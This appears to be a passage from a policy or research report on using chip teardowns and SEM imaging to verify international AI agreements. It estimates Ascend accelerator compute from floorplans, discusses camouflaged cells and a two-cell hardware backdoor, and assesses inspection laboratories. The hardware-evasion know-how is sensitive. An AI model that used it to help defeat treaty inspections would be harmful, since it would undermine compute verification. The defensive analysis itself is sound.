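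| Node | Changes missed in 2023 | Changes missed by the new method | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The thousands of false alarms at 65 nm arose because the software mistook bright specks in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the older method alongside theirs where vias are hard to detect.

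A method can find all 24 changes even though some cells look identical, because the experiment did not test the hardest cases. The 2023 team chose replacement cells at random, and most random replacements have visibly different vias. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the identical pairs at 28 nm, their method had very high miss rates. The sample is also small, so even if future changes resembled the planted ones, a perfect result on 24 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 12 per cent.

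When two cell types fit an image equally well, the software has to flag every such cell or none of them. The nine types in the identical pairs account for about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip. If the software flagged them all, inspectors could not resolve the flags by looking at the same images again.

### Four ways to resolve the ambiguity

Dorschel and colleagues think images that show doping could distinguish some of the look-alike cells, but they expect uniform quality across a whole die to be expensive and difficult to achieve. Inspectors could reduce the cost by using these images only for ambiguous cells in important parts of the circuit.

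Reading more layers helps distinguish some pairs. The lowest wiring layer, exposed from the front, may distinguish the inverter and NOR gate that look similar at 40 nm. It would show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm, because their contacts are in the same places. To read this layer, the laboratory would have to remove a more complicated mixture of materials, and the software would have to compare the outlines of wires instead of a few dots.

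Electrical tests require a working chip, so inspectors have to run them before opening the package or keep a second sample. *Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) explains the most systematic version of these tests, which also requires a netlist recovered from images. A program looks for an input that would give different outputs under two possible readings of the ambiguous gates. The tester applies that input to the working chip and discards every reading inconsistent with the measured output. These steps repeat until no input can distinguish the remaining readings.

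The search quickly becomes too large as circuits grow. In *Scalable IP Mimicry*, Fan, Rushevich and colleagues (2025) tried it on circuits with covert gates, with a 24-hour time limit. It ran out of time or memory on every circuit with more than about 300 nodes (a node is roughly one gate). Inspectors who hold the declared netlist have an easier task, because they only need to test whether the chip behaves as declared. But a hidden change that acts only under very rare conditions would probably pass this test. Fine needles can measure transistors or memory bits directly, but only one at a time, which is too slow for a whole die.

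Designers can also avoid the ambiguous cells, which adds far less overhead than the other solutions. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine ambiguous cell types from a 28 nm processor design and measured increases of 0.013 per cent in area, 0.047 per cent in delay and 0.022 per cent in power. Someone could still substitute an excluded cell later, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. An agreement could require new designs to leave out these cells, and inspectors could check the declared layout file for them. The rule would not help with chips already in use, or with a foundry that changes the doping.

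### Hiding a whole accelerator

All these techniques are most effective for hiding a few gates. A manufacturer hiding an accelerator has to disguise thousands of arithmetic blocks and the large memories that feed them. Camouflage changes what a gate appears to do, but the gate still takes up space, so an inspector could measure and count the repeated blocks without knowing what any particular gate does. Memory is especially easy to find. On the microcontroller that Zonenberg and colleagues studied, the main memory, the smaller memories and the antifuses are all recognisable in a photograph of the bare die.

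The strongest challenge to this argument comes from research on making one entire circuit look like another. *Designing with Deception* suggests that a security circuit could pass for a USB or memory controller. *Scalable IP Mimicry* extends the idea to larger circuits. Its largest example is a 45,740-node multiplier that resembles a circuit for calculating logarithms. Software trained to recognise circuits identified it as the logarithm circuit more often than as a multiplier. A designer could disguise one multiplication block and copy it across the die, so an accelerator's size alone does not rule out this kind of disguise.

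The disguise would make the multiplier larger. The version that preserved its function exactly had 1.28 times the area, estimated by counting gates, so a designer would have to remove about 22 per cent of the disguised blocks to fit the rest into the original space. A smaller version had 1.14 times the area but matched the intended function only 93 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and their decoy was about the same size as the real circuit. The disguise might mislead software about what each block does, but an inspector who saw the floorplan would still have good reason to ask why a chip needed thousands of logarithm circuits next to large memories and HBM.

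Reconfigurable chips are a more serious exception. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains many identical logic blocks, and its function depends on configuration data that it usually loads each time it starts. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) shows these blocks under a light microscope. Karadağ and colleagues explain that analysts have to recover the circuit from the configuration data because the chip's geometry does not contain it. An inspector who opened an FPGA could estimate how much logic it had but could not tell whether its owner used it for AI. A treaty would have to regulate large FPGAs by their capacity or monitor their use in some other way.

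A manufacturer could also leave the circuits undisguised and describe an accelerator as a graphics processor or a network chip. Graphics processors have legitimate uses for matrix-multiplication circuits, so finding those circuits in images would not settle what the chip was for. The treaty would need to define accelerators by measurable features, such as the number of multiplication blocks and the width of the memory connections. Counting blocks can also overstate what a chip can do. The microcontroller with the antifuses has four processor cores, but only two can run at a time. If a manufacturer declares that it has permanently disabled part of an accelerator, inspectors will have to examine the fuses or control circuits as well as the floorplan.

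Those control circuits may contain very few gates. If a treaty relied on one to limit a chip's speed or its links to other chips, a single look-alike cell might defeat the limit without changing the die area or floorplan. Legitimate camouflage could create the same uncertainty, because hiding a design from competitors also makes it harder to inspect. An agreement could require manufacturers to declare any camouflaged cells and keep them out of the circuits that enforce its limits.

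## How much analysis each treaty question needs

How much work an inspection needs depends mainly on the question it has to answer, because an accelerator is much harder to hide than a few gates. An inspectorate could save a great deal of effort by starting with the quickest examination and going further only while the answer was in doubt.

### Six steps of increasing effort

The available methods form a ladder of six steps.

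1. Markings and X-rays. The laboratory reads the package and makes a three-dimensional X-ray image without opening it.
2. Die size and floorplan. The laboratory opens the package, measures the dies, reads their markings and photographs the floorplan, meaning the arrangement of large blocks on each die.
3. One cross-section. The laboratory cuts lamellae from a die and measures the fins, gates and wires.
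4. One imaged layer. The laboratory exposes one layer across the whole die, usually the one with the transistors, and photographs all of it.
5. One extracted region. The laboratory images every layer in a small part of the die and recovers the netlist for that part.
6. Full-chip extraction. The laboratory does the same for the whole die, which would probably use up four or five samples.

The table applies these steps to the six questions an inspectorate might ask, with the third split in two. Each column assumes the inspectors also have the results of the earlier steps, a reference chip they trust and the declared layout file. "Settles" means little doubt would remain, "suggests" means the evidence could still mislead, and "open" means there is little evidence either way.

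| Question | Markings, X-rays | Floorplan | Cross-section | One layer | One region | Full chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it the declared product? | Suggests | Settles | Settles | Settles | Settles | Settles |
| 2. Which process and foundry made it? | Open | Suggests | Settles process, suggests foundry | No change | No change | No change |
| 3a. Is it an AI accelerator? | Suggests | Settles | Settles | Settles | Settles | Settles |
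| 3b. How much arithmetic hardware has it? | Open | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Settles | Settles |
| 4. What memory and links has it? | Suggests | Settles memory, suggests links | No change | No change | Settles | Settles |
| 5. Does the circuit differ from the declared one? | Open | Open | Open | Suggests | Suggests | Settles, except for look-alike cells |
| 6. Is it from an undeclared production run? | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

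Analyzing the processor in more detail does not always help. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT contain the same processor die, according to Epoch AI, but the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and two and a half times the bandwidth. Inspectors would have to examine the memory stacks to tell the two products apart, even if they had a complete netlist of the processor.

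X-rays can also give a first clue to the manufacturing process, at least for memory. Some of the Huawei phones that Ahmad and Wagner took apart contained memory from the Chinese company CXMT. They inferred the size of the memory dies from X-ray images and found it consistent with the known density of CXMT's G4 process, about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre. The method works for memory because most of a memory die consists of one repeated cell, whereas two processor dies of the same size can hold very different numbers of transistors.

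For the fifth question, a single confirmed alteration proves that the circuit differs from the declared one, even if the laboratory has imaged only one layer. If the laboratory finds no alteration, it has ruled out only the changes that would have been visible in that layer.

### Counting the blocks of a real accelerator

Tom's Hardware published photographs and measurements of two Huawei processor dies, which show how much an inspector could learn from a floorplan. The Ascend 910 die measures 14.6 by 31.25 millimetres, or 456 square millimetres. It has 32 identical cores in four clusters, four interfaces for HBM stacks and five for links to other dies. The later 910B die is larger, at 666 square millimetres, but has only 25 cores, which seem to be of a new design.

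An inspector would begin with the large repeated blocks and work out what each part does. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes an Ascend core as one unit for multiplying matrices and two for simpler vector arithmetic, each with its own memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each die of the 910C has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores. An inspector who counted all 72 as matrix multipliers would get three times the true number.

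Memory arrays are easier to recognise, because one cell repeats across the array and makes it look smooth. Dividing the array's area by the cell's area gives an upper limit on the array's capacity. Each vector core of the 910B has a working memory of 192 kibibytes, or about 1.6 million bits, according to *AscendFHE* (2026). On a "7 nm" process, one bit takes up about 0.027 square micrometres, so the memory covers at least 0.04 square millimetres. A patch that size is 0.2 millimetres wide and easy to see with a light microscope.

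The HBM interfaces lie at the edges of the die, next to the memory stacks. The Ascend 910 has four of them, each with 1,024 data connections, for a total of 4,096. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 1.2 terabytes a second, so each connection must carry about 2.3 gigabits a second. An inspector could count the connections in a photograph but would need to identify the type of memory to estimate their speed.

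### From a core count to arithmetic capacity

According to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026), the matrix unit in an Ascend core can perform one 16-by-16 matrix multiplication per clock cycle. Multiplying two such matrices takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The capacity of the whole die is therefore

operations per second = cores × 4,096 × 2 × clock speed

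With 32 cores and a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, the Ascend 910 should perform about 262 trillion operations a second. *SGEMM-cube* gives a figure of 256 trillion for 16-bit numbers. The estimate is just 2 per cent too high, but only the number of cores came from the photograph. The size of the matrix unit came from published descriptions, and the clock speed was an assumption.

The same calculation for the 910B, with 25 cores at 1 gigahertz, gives 205 trillion operations a second. The published figure is 295 trillion, 44 per cent more. *Ascend to Science* lists only 20 active cores for this chip, which implies a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz. The estimate used too many cores and too low a clock speed, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

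Estimating from die area is no more reliable. The 910B die is 46 per cent larger than the 910 die, and increasing the 910's capacity by the same proportion gives 374 trillion operations a second, which is 27 per cent too high. In xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025), an analyst guessed that the larger die would be 25 per cent faster, which gives 320 trillion and is 9 per cent too high, but nothing in the photograph could have shown that 25 per cent was the better guess.

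An inspector who had only the 910B floorplan and a description of its matrix unit could only estimate a range for the chip's capacity. If 20 to 25 cores were active at a clock speed of 1 to 2 gigahertz, the capacity would be between 164 and 410 trillion operations a second. *SGEMM-cube* puts the H100 at 989 trillion, so the chip would count as 0.17 to 0.41 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The owner could therefore keep 96 of these chips under the low estimate, 38 under the high estimate, or 53 under the published capacity figure.

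The floorplan shows that the 910B is a powerful accelerator, but it is not precise enough to set a limit on how many an owner may keep. Inspectors could narrow the range of performance estimates by measuring a working chip's clock speed before opening it, although the owner might have slowed the chip down for the test. They could also extract one core and count its multipliers.

The number of active cores is uncertain because chipmakers routinely switch some off, which lets them sell dies with a few faulty blocks. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the product uses 132, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper GH100 GPU Official*. Published descriptions can also disagree. *Ascend to Science* lists 25 active cores per die for the 910C, one more than the CloudMatrix384 paper. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting every block on the die, working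 or not, which would also remove any advantage from switching disabled blocks back on later.

Large graphics processors are harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* shows that the chip in Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has twelve clusters of repeated processing blocks around a central cache. The H100 has eight, and both chips contain circuits for multiplying matrices. The clearest difference is at the edges, where the H100 has interfaces for HBM and the gaming chip has interfaces for ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board. Whether the gaming chip counts as an AI accelerator therefore depends on the treaty's definition.

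Floorplans also don't show changes inside a block. Ahmad and Wagner saw no design difference between the smallest processor cores of Huawei's Kirin 9020 and 9030 phone chips, but in tests the newer cores did 14 per cent more integer arithmetic per clock cycle.

### A test with forty planted changes

Finding small changes in a circuit requires images of individual cells. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the best public test of this method, and Dorschel and colleagues reused its images. The team compared the four chips, which contained 3.4 million cells in all, with layout files that some of its members had secretly altered.

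Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers altered the design files because they could not alter finished chips. Moos, who had designed the chips for his doctorate, made ten changes to each file. In six places, the file named a different cell from the one on the chip. In the other four, the file showed only filler where the chip had a working cell. The analysts did not know where the changes were or what type of change to look for.

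The analysts milled each package open from the back, dissolved the silicon with choline hydroxide and photographed the lowest layer with an SEM. Software then overlaid the layout file on the stitched image. It had to move and rotate the file and also correct for stitching errors, which had stretched the image into a slight trapezoid. The software searched for added cells by looking for vias where there should have been filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label.

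| Node | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | SEM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm<sup>2</sup> | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm<sup>2</sup> | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm<sup>2</sup> | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm<sup>2</sup> | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software found all sixteen added cells, which makes sense because a working cell looks very different from filler. Dust and debris covered 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single hair could hide a whole row. Puschner and colleagues expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and better software to improve the results, and better software later found the three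 missed changes.

Because each chip had only ten changes, the 28 nm result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent. The test also covered only the cells, not the wiring above them, so it would not have detected a foundry's reconnection of two wires on a higher layer.

A harmful change can also be far smaller than ten cells. Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of a small processor so that every program would have full access to protected memory. They had to swap only two cells in the 28 nm version and three in the 65 nm version, without moving any wiring. They simulated the altered processors rather than manufacturing them, and used existing images of the same cell types to judge what an inspector would see.

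Both studies assume that the layout file is trustworthy and that any tampering happens at the factory. Under a treaty, the chip's owner would supply the file. An owner who wanted a hidden circuit could include it in the declared design, and the chip would then match the file. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the file itself for forbidden functions. Dorschel and colleagues further limit the attacker to swapping one standard cell for another, because they see no practical defence against a foundry with complete control over the silicon. A state with its own foundry would have that control.

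### Scaling the test to an accelerator

The 28 nm chip needed 36 hours of imaging for less than a square millimetre. At the same rate, an accelerator die would take

36 hours ÷ 0.962 mm<sup>2</sup> × 800 mm<sup>2</sup> ≈ 29,900 hours ≈ 3.4 years

for one layer on one microscope. A multi-beam microscope could cover that area in little more than a day with 4-nanometre pixels, so imaging time is an obstacle mainly for laboratories without one.

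False alarms would be a problem for every laboratory. At the 28 nm rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would produce about 300,000 of them. At a minute each, checking them would take an analyst 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. A current accelerator has several times as many cells per square millimetre, so it could take longer. The laboratory could reduce the work by imaging a second die, because a change in the masks would appear on both dies, while dust would rarely land on the same cell of each.

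### Reading a chip from one layer

A laboratory can image one layer much faster if it only needs to recognise the outlines of cells. Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, imaged a commercial "45 nm" processor (9.3 by 10.4 millimetres) this way. He heated the package on a hot plate, prised the die off with a knife and put it in hydrofluoric acid for less than ten minutes. The acid removed all the wiring and left only the sources and drains, the two ends of each transistor. Preparation took less than 40 minutes and cost a few dollars per sample.

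An SEM then took about 4,500 images overnight, in 8.5 hours. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would take 70 hours, compared with the 3.4 years implied by the 2023 test. The main reason for the difference is that Courbon used larger pixels, about 65 nanometres wide, though a standard cell was still 29 pixels tall.

Cells on current chips are much smaller. Those on SMIC's N+3 process are 228 nanometres high, so covering that height with 29 pixels would require pixels of about 8 nanometres. A single-beam microscope would need about 200 days to image an accelerator die at that resolution, instead of three. The acid method might not work on such a chip, since Courbon tested it only on nodes from 130 to 45 nanometres, which have flat transistors instead of fins.

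The remaining shapes do not directly show what a cell does, because the gates and the lowest wires are missing. Courbon instead inferred this from the cells' width, number and position. A cell's width indicates how many transistors it has, and the widest cells are usually flip-flops. Thirty-two identical flip-flops side by side suggest a 32-bit register. A cluster of cells that appear nowhere else might belong to an encryption unit. He tried the pattern recognition on 1/250 of the chip and found the processor too complex to continue the statistical analysis.

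If inspectors have the declared design, Courbon suggests comparing the cells found on the die with the designer's list of cells and their positions. The list does not reveal how each cell works inside. This comparison would catch a cell that was missing, added or replaced by one with a different outline, but it could miss almost any change on some chips. One 90 nm smart-card chip that Courbon examined had an unusually regular transistor layer because its maker had set the function entirely in the metal above. Two chips made this way could have identical transistors but completely different functions.

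### Extracting one region

A laboratory can find changes in the wiring only by imaging every layer, but it can often limit the imaging to a small area. In the Ascend 910B, 25 cores share 666 square millimetres, so each core covers at most about 27 square millimetres. A multi-beam microscope that takes two minutes per square millimetre could image thirty layers of that area in 27 hours, not counting the time to remove the layers.

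The laboratory may not have to identify every cell in the region. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, by Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a way to compare wiring alone. Commercial design tools expect a layout to include transistors, but a layout recovered from images of the metal layers has none, so the team extended these tools to compare which pieces of metal connect to each other. Inspectors could use this method to check a region against the declared file before deciding whether to recover its full netlist.

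Extracting one core shows how many multipliers it contains, but the other 24 might be different. A single-layer image of the whole die would show whether they have the same cells in the same places. Together, the two steps should give a reliable total for the arithmetic hardware, because it consists of many thousands of cells and would be very hard to alter through wiring alone.

Small control circuits are less suited to this approach. Suppose a treaty requires a circuit that limits the speed of links between chips. The declared layout would show inspectors where to find it, and the laboratory could extract that region to confirm that the circuit was present and correctly connected. But a second circuit elsewhere on the die could bypass the limit. To rule that out, the laboratory would have to trace every wire that could control the links, and these wires might run across much of the chip.

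### Why imaging cannot reveal overproduction

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes chip factory inspections as a way to determine the "quantity and nature" of what the factories produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for inspectors to look for unauthorised production and missing on-chip safeguards. Destructive analysis is well suited to determining what a chip is, but it provides almost no information about how many were produced.

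A foundry that declares 1,000 wafers of an accelerator a month but makes 1,100 gains up to 6,000 undeclared dies a month, at sixty dies per wafer. These dies come from the declared masks and process, so even full-chip extraction would only confirm that they matched the declaration. Inspectors would probably never receive one anyway, because they sample declared stock and the foundry would send the extra dies elsewhere.

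Imaging is more useful when a chip is found where it should not be. TSMC suspended shipments to its customer Sophgo after the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B proved to match Sophgo's order, according to The Jakarta Post's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024). Under a treaty, inspectors could likewise use a chip from a secret data centre to identify which factory and customer to investigate.

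The teardown could not show how many of these dies Huawei had. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that the figure of more than two million came from government officials who spoke to CSIS, a Washington research institute. SemiAnalysis's estimate was up to 900,000 dies higher, and opening more packages would not have narrowed the gap.

### Revisions, dates and process drift

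Some features vary between dies of the same design, and these might occasionally expose an undeclared production run. Designers often fix faults by changing a few masks, and they usually mark the new revision on the die. If a foundry declared that it had stopped production before a revision existed, one die with that revision would prove the declaration false. An undeclared revision would also be a discrepancy. But a foundry can avoid both risks by making its undeclared wafers with masks it has already declared.

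Date codes are weaker evidence, because the manufacturer prints them and they date the package, not the die. One of the CXMT memory packages that Ahmad and Wagner examined dates from week 45 of 2025, so it must have been attached to the phone processor beneath it after that, but the processor itself could be much older. Similarly, a late date code on a Huawei 910C would not have contradicted TSMC's statement that the dies were old, because Huawei could have assembled the chip from stockpiled dies.

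Inspectors could in principle date the die itself from process drift, because factories adjust their machines over time. In the Sandia experiment on identifying factories, two production lots from the same factory could also be told apart. If inspectors had reference chips from every declared lot, a chip that matched none of them would be suspicious. Inspectors would first have to show that chips differ more between lots than between wafers in one lot or between the centre and edge of a wafer.

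A foundry could still defeat this test by hiding wafers from a declared lot. A lot typically contains 25 wafers. If the foundry declared 20 and reported the other five as scrap, it would gain up to 300 dies with the same drift as the declared ones. Inspectors could catch this only by watching the wafers or requiring the foundry to hand over its scrap.

Individual serial numbers offer a better chance of detecting extra dies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which the manufacturer could store in antifuses on the die. An extra die would need either an unregistered number or a copy of a registered one. If a foundry made a million declared chips and one copy of each, and inspectors could sample freely from all two million, reading about 3,000 numbers would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding a duplicate. They could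 usually read the numbers electronically and open only the suspicious chips. But if the owner kept all the copies in a secret data centre, inspectors could read every number in the declared data centres without finding a duplicate.

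## Who could do the work

Some laboratories could already open a suspicious chip and identify its maker. Most work for chip companies, investors or Western governments, so the owner of a Chinese accelerator would have reason to doubt their neutrality. The table summarises the public record of the main laboratories. None of them has published the complete circuit of a current accelerator.

| Laboratory | Work shown publicly | Most advanced process | Whom it works for |
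|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Identifying processes, dies and memory; measuring single transistors | Intel 18A | Chip companies, lawyers, investors |
| SemiAnalysis | X-rays, floorplans and cross-sections | SMIC N+3 | Clients interested in data-centre chips |
| Battelle and the US Air Force Research Laboratory | Methods for checking chips from untrusted foundries | "14 nm" | US government |
| Varioscale | Delayering from the back, as far as M2 | "10 nm" | US intelligence research, among others |
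| Fraunhofer EMFT | Even delayering over several millimetres | "7 nm" | Public bodies and industry |
| Nanyang Technological University | Software that traces wires in images | Structures down to about 20 nm | Academic research |
| Chip makers' own laboratories | Lamellae and delayering of small areas | "2 nm" | Their own companies |

### Commercial laboratories

TechInsights, based in Ottawa, has the strongest public record on the chips a treaty would cover. Its analysts found the TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators and identified SMIC's N+3 process six months before SemiAnalysis published measurements of it. TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* lists circuit extraction, process analysis, and performance tests on accelerator cards and whole servers. An inspectorate could use those tests to measure a working chip's speed before destroying it. The company's customers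 include chip designers, foundries, car-parts suppliers, patent lawyers and investors.

The firm had little competition until June 2026, when SemiAnalysis announced a laboratory in Oregon that it had spent 18 months building. Ahmad and Wagner say the laboratory had already earned money from teardowns of data-centre chips. One teardown was of an optical engine, a component that converts electrical signals into light, built with TSMC's technology for a large customer they do not name.

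SemiAnalysis has so far published X-rays, floorplans and cross-sections, but no netlist. Its collection of reference chips also seems small. Its first report covered a phone chip, but it had not opened that chip's predecessor, the Kirin 9020, and used photographs by another analyst, Kurnal. TechInsights has a clear advantage here, because identifying a process depends on comparing the sample with chips of known origin.

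### Government-funded and academic laboratories

Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation in Ohio, works with the US Air Force Research Laboratory on a problem much like a treaty inspector's. Kimura and colleagues, from both organisations, point out that designers usually cannot watch a foundry make their chips. The researchers want to determine, with a measurable level of confidence, whether a finished chip is authentic and whether anyone has added something malicious. The main difference is that an American chip designer wants the check to succeed, while a treaty inspector may face a designer who is cheating.

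Varioscale's engineers produced most of the best public evidence on delayering a whole modern processor. Much of that work came out of RAVEN, a US intelligence research programme. That connection would make it hard to persuade a Chinese company to let Varioscale examine its chips.

*Homogenous Delayering* (Kovac, 2023), from the Fraunhofer EMFT research institute in Munich, presents methods and results down to 7 nm. The work comes from an analysis laboratory certified at level 6 of 7 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The certificate is better evidence that the laboratory can protect sensitive work than that it can delayer an accelerator. Kovac discusses keeping the surface even over several millimetres, but an accelerator die is nearly thirty millimetres across.

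Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore helped develop SAMSEM, the software that traces wires on unfamiliar chips. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, which could make the university acceptable to both. SAMSEM is evidence of skill in analyzing chip images, but an inspectorate would also need a laboratory that could produce the images.

### Chip makers and Chinese laboratories

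The best-equipped laboratories probably belong to the chip makers. According to Torrance and James, every wafer factory has instruments to control its process and find faults, and Chipworks used laboratory-scale versions of them. Engineers at Intel, Nvidia, NXP and GlobalFoundries have published work on preparing samples. But each of these laboratories would be inspecting either its owner's chips or a competitor's.

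The same reasoning suggests that China has considerable ability to do this work, though its companies publish little about it. SMIC could hardly have developed N+3 without measuring its own fins and wires, so it must be able to make and photograph lamellae from FinFET chips. The memory maker CXMT presumably has similar equipment.

China also has suitable organisations outside the factories. Cellixsoft, a Beijing company, sells circuit analysis services and software. CEPREI, a testing institute under the industry ministry, carries out destructive physical analysis, for which China has its own military standard, GJB 4027. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built the HWRE-Bench test for AI agents that read layouts.

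There is much less public evidence of what these organisations can do with a current accelerator than of what TechInsights can do, but an inspectorate should be careful about treating that as a difference in skill. A blind test would compare laboratories more fairly than counting their publications would.

### Conflicts of interest

TechInsights earns most of its money from findings it can sell more than once. Its majority owner is a fund run by the private equity firm Oakley Capital. Oakley Capital's *TechInsights* describes a shift under Oakley's ownership from one-off projects to subscriptions, and gives the recurring share of revenue as 80 per cent in one place and 65 per cent in another. An earlier Oakley fund, which bought into TechInsights in 2017, made a gross return of about 18.8 times its money, according to CVC's *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment* (2021).

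An inspectorate would have to forbid this kind of resale. The firm doing the analysis would then be paid only once for a report that it might otherwise sell to dozens of subscribers. Even with a ban on resale, its engineers would remember what they had learned. Someone who had spent a month measuring a Huawei die for the inspectorate could be asked by a rival foundry the next month to compare Huawei's process with its own.

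A laboratory could also be too lenient, because it would have a financial reason to give a large customer's chip the benefit of the doubt if it failed an inspection. Advance knowledge of a failed inspection could also be worth a lot to stock market investors. Separate staff, a declared list of customers and the technical measures for protecting secrets would reduce these conflicts.

SemiAnalysis has most of the same conflicts and also publishes opinions on export controls. Its N+3 report argues that sanctions aimed only at SMIC become less effective as its technology spreads to other Chinese factories. That may well be correct, but China would probably object to having a participant in that debate judge its chips.

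### The reported sale of TechInsights

Ahmad and Wagner wrote in June 2026 that TechInsights was up for sale and had invested too little in equipment. Both claims came from a direct competitor, which announced its own laboratory in the same article. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* noted that there was no official confirmation.

Later news does not settle the matter. In August, *Update note from QuotedData*, paid for by Oakley's listed investment company, Oakley Capital Investments, still named TechInsights as one of the company's portfolio companies. On 28 October, the company agreed to sell 23 per cent of its interest in Fund IV, which holds the majority stake in TechInsights, according to its *Partial Asset Sale and Q3 2026 Trading update*. The fund kept its companies, so the sale does not confirm the rumour, but it does show how the people who profit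 from a contractor can change while its direct owner stays the same.

An inspectorate should expect TechInsights to be sold eventually, because private equity funds buy companies in order to sell them, and Fund IV has held its stake since March 2022. Over a treaty lasting decades, a chip company or an investor with links to a government could buy it. The contract would have to give the inspectorate the right to approve a new owner, or to end the work and recover its samples and images.

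### China's listing of TechInsights

Governments can also ban a contractor from doing business in their country. On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg reported TechInsights' findings on the Ascend 910C, China's Ministry of Commerce added TechInsights to its "unreliable entity list". The other thirteen organisations added that day were mostly defence companies. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the listed organisations may not trade with China or make new investments there, and nobody in China may do business with them. The last ban applies particularly to "the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information".

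That wording was probably written with TechInsights in mind. CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), an annotated translation of the notice by a Japanese trade-control centre, says that earlier listings relied mainly on the bans on trade and investment. The notice names ten TechInsights companies, including those in Japan, South Korea and the United States, so the firm cannot avoid the ban by using another branch.

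China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) gave three reasons for the listings: military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China", and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which applied to TechInsights. The third is the most likely, because the firm had been exposing Huawei's chip secrets since 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets*, 2025). China announced broad new controls on rare earths on the same day, so the listing may have been part of a larger trade dispute, and its timing does not prove that the 910C teardown triggered it.

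The ban has not stopped TechInsights from studying Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* predicted that the firm would keep taking apart any products it could acquire, and two months later TechInsights identified N+3 in a new Huawei phone. But for a treaty inspection, a Chinese manufacturer would have to provide samples, reference chips and the declared layout file, and the ban forbids it to send any of these to TechInsights.

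The listing appears to still be in force. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, shows no revocation date. China relaxed some earlier listings in November 2025, but Reuters' *China rolls back, suspends retaliatory measures against some US entities* (2025) says the change covered American entities listed that March and April. According to Global Trade Alert, China extended the relief in November 2026 for eleven of the companies listed in April. Neither change covered TechInsights, a Canadian company listed in October 2025.

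If China joined an AI agreement, it could remove TechInsights from the list. It could also put the firm back on the list during a dispute, when the inspectorate would need the laboratory most. An inspectorate that depended on TechInsights alone would then be unable to continue.

### The law on taking chips apart

The main chip-making countries generally allow reverse engineering. Photographing and redrawing every layer of a chip copies its layout, which the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 would normally prohibit. But the Act, as quoted by Torrance and James, makes an exception for copying "for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating the concepts or techniques" in the chip. It also lets the analyst use the results in a new chip if its layout is original. The exception therefore protects the laboratory but does little to protect the owner, whose competitors may lawfully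 learn from the analysis.

Other countries have similar rules. A 1986 European directive exempts copying for analysis, evaluation or teaching. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, incorporates most of an earlier treaty on chip layouts that bars countries from outlawing copying done solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching. China's 2001 regulations contain a comparable exception. A treaty inspection would probably qualify as evaluation, but no court has ruled on this because no such inspection has taken place.

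Trade secrets law also permits the work when the laboratory has bought the chip openly. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. The European Union's directive of the same year allows people to learn secrets by disassembling a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a legal duty not to.

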